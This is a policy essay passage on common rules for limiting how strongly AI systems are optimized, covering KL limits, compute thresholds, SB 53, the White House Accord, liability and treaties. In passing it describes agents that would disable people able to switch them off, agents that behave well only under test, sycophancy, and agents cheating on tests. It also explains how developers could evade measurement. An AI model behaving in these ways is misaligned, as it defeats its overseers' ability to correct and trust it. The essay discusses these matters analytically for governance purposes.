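The US government showed less interest in slowing down than the companies did. When Donald Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News quoted him that month as saying the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". This is the objection's reasoning applied to countries, and it adds a difficulty because a government can discourage limits at every company in its country.

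The two presidents agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The Trump administration says the dialogue is about "superintelligence", while the Chinese government's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, but warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. The next talks were due in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

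EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come. Public statements had not explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

Nothing on the published agenda would limit how fast either country develops AI or how strongly its developers optimize their models. A government would learn from an alert that a rival's system had already failed, which might prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis but wouldn't show that the rival is careful the rest of the time. The exchange on testing could be more useful for optimization limits, since two countries are unlikely to agree on a limit if they can't agree on how to detect over-optimization.

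## The case for a common rule, and whether one could be enforced

When OpenAI and Anthropic ask for rules that would bind their rivals too, they are assuming that much of what a developer loses by limiting optimization is its rank among competitors. If every developer accepts the same limit, the ranking need not change much. Buyers get somewhat weaker products, but no developer loses customers to a less careful rival. In Gan's model, a lab that delays for a year on its own has to remove about two thirds of its danger to come out ahead, but if all three labs delay, removing 2% is enough.

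Supporters of a common rule accept most of the competitive objection and conclude that someone other than individual developers has to decide how strongly AI systems may optimize. It is harder to settle what the rule would forbid and how to detect a breach.

### What makes rivals cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat careful development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful but each expects to gain by cutting corners. In their analysis, a company should cooperate if

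p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where p is its estimate of the probability that its rival will cooperate. The company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only its rival cooperates, and d if neither does.

Suppose two firms would each earn $10 billion a year if both kept an optimization limit, but only $6 billion if neither did, because accidents would frighten customers away. A firm that drops the limit alone earns $12 billion and leaves its rival with $4 billion. Each firm therefore earns $2 billion more by dropping the limit, whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn $6 billion. If a law adds an expected penalty of more than $2 billion for dropping the limit, both firms keep it and each earns $10 billion, which is $4 billion a year more than without the law.

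Firms that trust each other may keep their limits even without a penalty. If customers dislike firms that abandon their limits, so that a firm dropping its limit alone earns $9 billion instead of $12 billion, each firm should keep its limit if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If a firm that keeps its limit alone also earns $5 billion instead of $4 billion, it need only be a little more than half sure. Askell and colleagues add that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves, which makes transparency valuable. An optimization limit is poorly suited to building trust because neither rivals nor buyers can see a KL penalty.

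Other industries offer some encouragement. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they mostly don't compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make them pay for more of the harm when a product fails. The paper also compares two US self-regulation schemes. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects power plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

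Limiting optimization is a bigger sacrifice for companies than most safety measures. Askell and colleagues stress that firms can cooperate on safety spending while still competing on research. But a limit on optimization restricts performance, much like their example of a speed cap on self-driving cars, and companies will be more reluctant to give up something they sell.

A common limit would also favour companies that can afford the most pre-training, because a developer restricted to a small departure from its base policy has to compete mainly by improving that base policy. A newcomer that hoped to catch up with a clever RL method would lose its best chance. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of plans to slow AI development have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. An optimization limit would be quite vulnerable to this criticism,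 and established firms might support it because it could protect them.

### A ban on long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter common rule for "long-term planning agents". They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The abstract also mentions mandatory reporting.

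Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning on a 2024 podcast from the Center for AI Policy. Very advanced RL agents will probably be extremely good at maximizing their reward, and maximizing it fully means removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch the agent off. As in the pink-car problem, the agent always has a reason to do more, because each further precaution makes an interruption slightly less likely.

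Cohen doesn't think testing can replace a ban. An agent that recognizes a test has a strong incentive to behave well until its developer releases it. Even if hundreds of papers showed that a test works on the best current agents, the test would still fail on the first agent that recognized it.

Cohen's own alternative design shows why he thinks a rule is necessary. In "Boxed Myopic AI", an agent works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it receives before the door opens. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, so the agent has no reason to influence the world outside. Cohen thinks developers could build this, but accepts that the agent couldn't interact quickly with the rest of the economy. Jakub Kraus, the podcast's host, replied with the competitive objection that businesses would by default feel pressure to build AI without such a constraint.

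Cohen accepts that the ban would catch some harmless systems, and he isn't optimistic about drawing a tight boundary around the dangerous ones. He would exempt systems that are essentially pure imitations of people, and he suggests a threshold for training compute below which developers could do as they liked. He calls that threshold crude and is unsure where it should be, mentioning figures from 10²⁰-something to 10³⁰-something operations.

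The definition also ignores how strongly an agent optimizes. A quantilizer that ranks plans by their long-term results prefers better plans to worse ones, so it would arguably count as a long-term planning agent even at q = 0.5. The ban would therefore treat a cautious quantilizer no more leniently than a maximizer until someone could show that quantilizers are safe. Cohen says that governments should relax the rule as the science improves, and the 1/q ceiling might help show that quantilizers are safe enough for this.

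The word "designed" could also leave a gap, because a company that trains a model on hour-long tasks can say it designed a short-term planner, even if the model learns habits that serve goals months away. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as technically RL systems whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since made RL a much larger part of training, so imitators are now harder to distinguish from planners than when he proposed the exemption.

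### What a rule could measure

A rule on optimization strength needs a quantity that an inspector can measure. The table compares five candidates.

| Measure | What an inspector must see | Can outsiders check it? | How well it tracks optimization strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from a base policy | The probabilities both models give to the same answers | Only with access to both models | Well on average, badly for rare actions |
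| Quantile q | The base policy, the scorer and the code that picks outputs | Hardly at all | Very well, but only for true quantilizers |
| RL training compute | Chip records, and logs of what each job did | Partly, from chips and electricity use | Badly, since some methods get more from each operation |
| Planning horizon | How the developer set rewards and the length of tasks | Partly, by testing the finished system | Badly, since a short-term planner can still optimize hard |
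| Search at use | Logs of how many answers the system tries and how long it reasons | Partly, from prices and response times | Well for search, but it misses training |

KL divergence is probably the best of these for language models, and fairly easy to measure. An inspector needs only a sample of the trained model's answers and the probabilities both models give them. If the log probability ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, 10,000 answers are enough to estimate the divergence to within about 0.2 nats.

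Because KL divergence is an average, though, the inspector could easily miss a rare disaster. If training raises a dangerous action's probability from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the measured divergence barely changes, and the 10,000 answers have only about a 10% chance of including the action. A strict quantile would rule out such an increase, but the inspector would have to examine the code that selects outputs to verify it. Few developers use quantilizers anyway.

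A limit on planning horizons would be easy to write but also easy to evade. Designers of RL systems often use a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. But 100 steps take less than two minutes if the agent acts every second and more than three months if it acts once a day. A rule would have to fix the length of a step as well as the discount factor, and even then the system might learn longer-term goals than the ones it was rewarded for.

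A limit on search while a model is in use could stop a company from generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best. But the company could do that search once, train a new model on the best answers, and sell a product that generates only one answer at a time. The limit would also need to cover the search that produced the training data.

Regulators know most about compute because several laws already use it to identify powerful models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, support using it as an initial filter but say that compute alone should generally not determine which precautions a developer must take. They call it a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. It is probably cruder still for optimization, because total training compute doesn't distinguish learning to imitate text from learning to maximize a reward.

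The filter may also be getting worse. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators could follow the growth of pre-training through the resources it uses, and could roughly predict a new model's abilities. He argues that progress through larger pre-training may be ending, which would undermine rules that depend on it. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes to regulate agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. This would suit a system that builds a dangerous plan out of many small, ordinary choices, but it measures what an agent does without supervision more than how hard it optimizes.

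Companies can game even a rule based on counting operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting them consistently, partly to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. A cap on RL compute could easily have that effect. Applying a KL penalty usually requires running a copy of the reference model, so if those operations counted towards the cap, a developer could train for longer by dropping the penalty.

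Laws can have a problem similar to over-optimization. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for rules that become ineffective or harmful when a legal proxy stops working as intended. Any measure in the table could become such a proxy once a law gave developers a reason to score well on it. A regulator would therefore do better to combine several measures, and change them when developers found ways around them, than to rely on one.

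### Why a KL rule must fix the reference model

Developers often replace the reference model during training, so a law that capped KL divergence would limit very little unless it specified the reference model. Forbidding replacements during RL wouldn't be enough either. A company could generate many answers, keep the best 1%, train the model to imitate them, and declare the result its new base model. After three rounds, some answers could be a million times more likely than they were originally, but the measured divergence from the newest base model would still be zero.

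A workable rule would therefore have to specify the reference model before any such selection begins. The developer could give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short code that changes if the weights change. The regulator would then measure every later version against that model. The developer would also have to keep a copy of the model and prove which models descended from it.

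The choice of reference model isn't obvious. A model fresh from pre-training is the hardest to disguise, but it imitates internet text, including scams and malicious code, so nobody should trust all of its behaviour. A model that has also learned from carefully chosen examples is a better base policy, but the developer chooses the examples. Even a freshly pre-trained model may have learned from text written by older models trained heavily with RL. Some of the old optimization then becomes part of the new base policy, and a KL limit won't count it.

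The rule also has to specify which prompts are tested and whether the limit applies per answer or per token. A model might stay very close to its base policy in casual conversation and move far from it on hacking tasks, so the company would prefer an inspector to test conversation. If the limit is 10 nats per answer, a model that moves 0.01 nats per token reaches it after 1,000 tokens. If the limit is 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task can move 1,000 nats in total. A per-answer limit could therefore make long reasoning impossible, while a per-token limit gives the most freedom to the systems that take the most actions.

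A determined regulator could do all of this by writing a technical standard and revising it every year, but it would be setting a number on weak evidence. Researchers have measured over-optimization mostly in small models, and the point at which it begins depends on the proxy. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't judge a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient, and a single KL limit for every kind of training could well be both. A limit of ten nats, for example, might be far too loose for a model trained on user approval and needlessly strict for one that solves maths problems with checkable answers.

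### What current laws require

Existing AI laws mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using such thresholds to trigger further scrutiny. The duty to mitigate might give European regulators a basis for asking a developer to limit optimization, but the act doesn't set any such limit.

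California's SB 53 is more revealing, because it applies to several of the leading developers and explicitly counts RL. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* defines a frontier model as one trained with a total of more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and RL. A developer that uses 11 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 0.1 × 10²⁵ for RL is therefore covered, while one that uses 5 × 10²⁵ for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for RL is not, although it has done 40 times as much RL.

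SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law doesn't limit how strongly anyone may train a model, but a company that wrote an optimization limit into its framework would have a legal duty to keep it. SB 53 therefore comes closer than any promise on a company website to making a voluntary limit binding.

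A company can easily escape the duty by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets, and it could well count its KL settings among them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. In the earlier example, dropping a limit earned a firm $2 billion a year. If the government had a 10% chance of catching the firm, the fine would have to be more than $20 billion to change the firm's decision.

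SB 53's protections for whistleblowers may matter more than the fine. If a developer can remove a limit by changing one line of code, outsiders won't see the change, but several employees will probably know about it. The law forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing safety risks who tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger to the public. It may not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety.

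The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered. This could lead to better ways of counting RL, but the review concerns which developers the law applies to, not how strongly they may optimize.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to have safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. It also lets developers choose how hard to train their models.

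### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Donald Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies to have four layers of oversight: controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks these controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members that receives the results.

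The accord doesn't limit speed, as Gan points out, and it doesn't limit the strength of optimization either. An auditor could check a KL limit if a company chose to include one among its controls, but no company has to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Two signatories could therefore pass audits of very different quality, and a company that chose a strict auditor would have no assurance that its rivals had done the same.

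The accord is also voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the agreement isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord looks more like the chemical industry's scheme than the nuclear industry's, since no regulator can punish a company that ignores it.

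The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. If auditors spend a few years learning to inspect training, legislators will have a better idea of what they can require. An optimization limit would be much easier to enforce once outsiders routinely had access to training records.

### Laws that do restrict a proxy

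Some governments have already restricted what companies may optimize, though in social media rather than AI training. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, from 2024, forbids platforms to show users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law covers feeds that choose or rank posts using information about the user or their device. A feed of the latest posts from accounts the child follows is still allowed. California's SB 976, passed the same year, has similar restrictions.

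Both laws have been slow to take effect. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the restrictions take effect 180 days after the rules become final. The trade group NetChoice challenged California's SB 976 on free-speech grounds, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a provision on hiding "like" counts from children. California's requirement that platforms work out which users are children begins in January 2027.

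These laws avoid most of the measurement problem because they don't have to define how much engagement is too much. They take away the personal data that makes strong optimization of engagement possible, and they do this for children, who are particularly at risk. A platform can still maximize clicks on a child's feed by showing whatever is most popular, but it can't learn what keeps that particular child scrolling.

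A similar rule for AI might forbid developers from training chatbots on how often children come back, or on the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Auditors could check for a forbidden kind of data more easily than they could judge whether a KL penalty was strong enough, and employees would recognize a breach. Such a rule would work best for proxies that people already know are harmful. It would do much less to stop a coding agent from learning to cheat on its tests, because the developer can't stop rewarding working code.

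Compliance with the feed laws is also partly visible to outsiders. A parent or a journalist can open a child's account and check whether the posts are in date order, but using a chatbot doesn't reveal which ratings shaped its training. Companies are also likely to challenge a rule on training in court, as NetChoice did with the rules on feeds, so even a well-designed limit might take years to come into force.

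### Safety cases and outside evaluators

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should need a safety case before a frontier RL run could continue. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead, and engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used them. For RL, this approach avoids having to choose one KL limit for every model. A developer could instead show at each checkpoint how far the model has moved, whether fresh human judgements are still improving along with the proxy, and what the model does when it has a chance to cheat.

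Pausing optimization to measure the true score would reveal over-optimization, at least where it causes harm that evaluators know how to measure. Whether the developer would then stop depends on who judges the results. If the developer does, a team close to a launch can fairly easily persuade itself that it can continue, and rivals have no reason to believe its judgment.

Safety cases can be part of a common rule if an outside party judges them. Gan's paper draws on an example from the AI Futures Project in which third-party assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In that example, the cap reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are the forecasters' own judgements, so they show only how much some supporters hope to reduce the risk, and that even they expect a large risk to remain.

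After Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, who could do some of this work. To verify an optimization limit, the evaluators would need the training settings, the original reference model, and permission to run both it and the trained model on prompts they choose. They would also need to watch continuously or see complete logs, because a developer could restore the limit for an inspection and remove it the next day. Evaluators may find it hard to report unfavorable findings if the company can choose and dismiss them.

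A more radical way to weaken the incentive to race would be for every lab to immediately publish everything it learned about improving capabilities. Gan finds that the labs would then slow to the pace of a common rule without anyone enforcing one, because no lab could get ahead and speeding up would only bring the danger forward for all of them. Gan accepts that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. Companies also seem unlikely to be more willing to give up their most valuable secrets than to accept a limit on optimization.

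### Liability

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, governments could let them choose their own limits. Askell and colleagues explain why lawsuits are unlikely to make developers pay in full. The harm from a disaster could exceed what a company or its insurer can pay. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are spread too widely to attribute to one company. Future generations can't sue. If AI advances very quickly, a company could gain a decisive advantage long before a court reached a verdict.

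Liability is more promising for ordinary accidents, such as a trading system that harms other investors. Courts commonly ask whether a defendant took reasonable care, and a widely accepted optimization limit would help them decide. LawAI suggests courts might treat a model's training compute as a sign that its developer should have foreseen harm. A record showing that the developer weakened its KL penalty just before an accident could be much more damaging evidence.

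California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if state-approved private organizations certified that they met those organizations' safety standards. The bill didn't require an optimization limit, but a certifier could have made one a condition. However, certifiers might compete for customers, and a developer that disliked a strict limit could look for a certifier without one. Certifiers would then be under pressure to loosen their standards, much as developers are under pressure to optimize harder.

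Even a fairly modest liability bill can fail. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which concerned disasters causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. On the Center for AI Policy podcast, recorded shortly before the veto, Cohen said the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had stirred up much of the opposition. He thought critics were inconsistent in fearing liability for harms they dismissed as speculative, but he accepted that some academics were legitimately concerned about losing access to open models. Opponents would have a stronger complaint against a bill that restricted performance directly.

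### Agreements between companies

Companies could also try to agree on a limit among themselves, but competition law is an obstacle. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to limit how good their products are looks a lot like one. Good intentions may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

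Askell and colleagues offer a way to tell good agreements between companies from bad ones. A price war hurts companies but helps their customers, so the law is right to stop companies from agreeing to end it. An agreement to reduce pollution, however, protects people outside the market. A limit that prevents accidents is like the pollution agreement, while one that only saves companies the expense of improving their products is like price fixing. But a single KL limit could do both, and a court would have to decide which effect mattered more.

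Companies can reduce the legal risk by making promises separately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on embedded evaluators, or by sharing test methods without agreeing on how far to train. The safest course is to ask legislators for a rule, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. This may partly explain why developers who say they want a slower pace so often ask the government to impose it.

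### Agreements between states

A national rule gives AI companies a reason to move abroad. Askell and colleagues point out that these companies can generally relocate fairly easily, so countries may compete to have the lightest regulation. A rule for every competitor would have to cover both American and Chinese developers, and each government would want proof that the other was complying.

Compute is the obvious thing to verify. Chips are physical objects, a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. Cohen suggests treaties with verification, or restrictions on exports to countries that won't sign. A treaty that verified compute could plausibly limit the total size of training runs.

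Optimization is much harder to verify from chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only three days for an RL run of 10²⁵. RL also consists largely of generating answers and scoring them, so an inspector who saw only the electricity meter could easily mistake it for ordinary use by customers. Inspectors would need access to the software to find out what the chips were doing, and a government might refuse because that access could also reveal military or commercial secrets.

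According to Fudenberg and Koh, over 1,300 computer scientists have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asks the US government to back international work on tools for slowing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh also cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. Such a threat might deter a training run large enough for satellites or spies to detect, but it would do little to enforce a KL limit, because neither country would know when the other had changed it.
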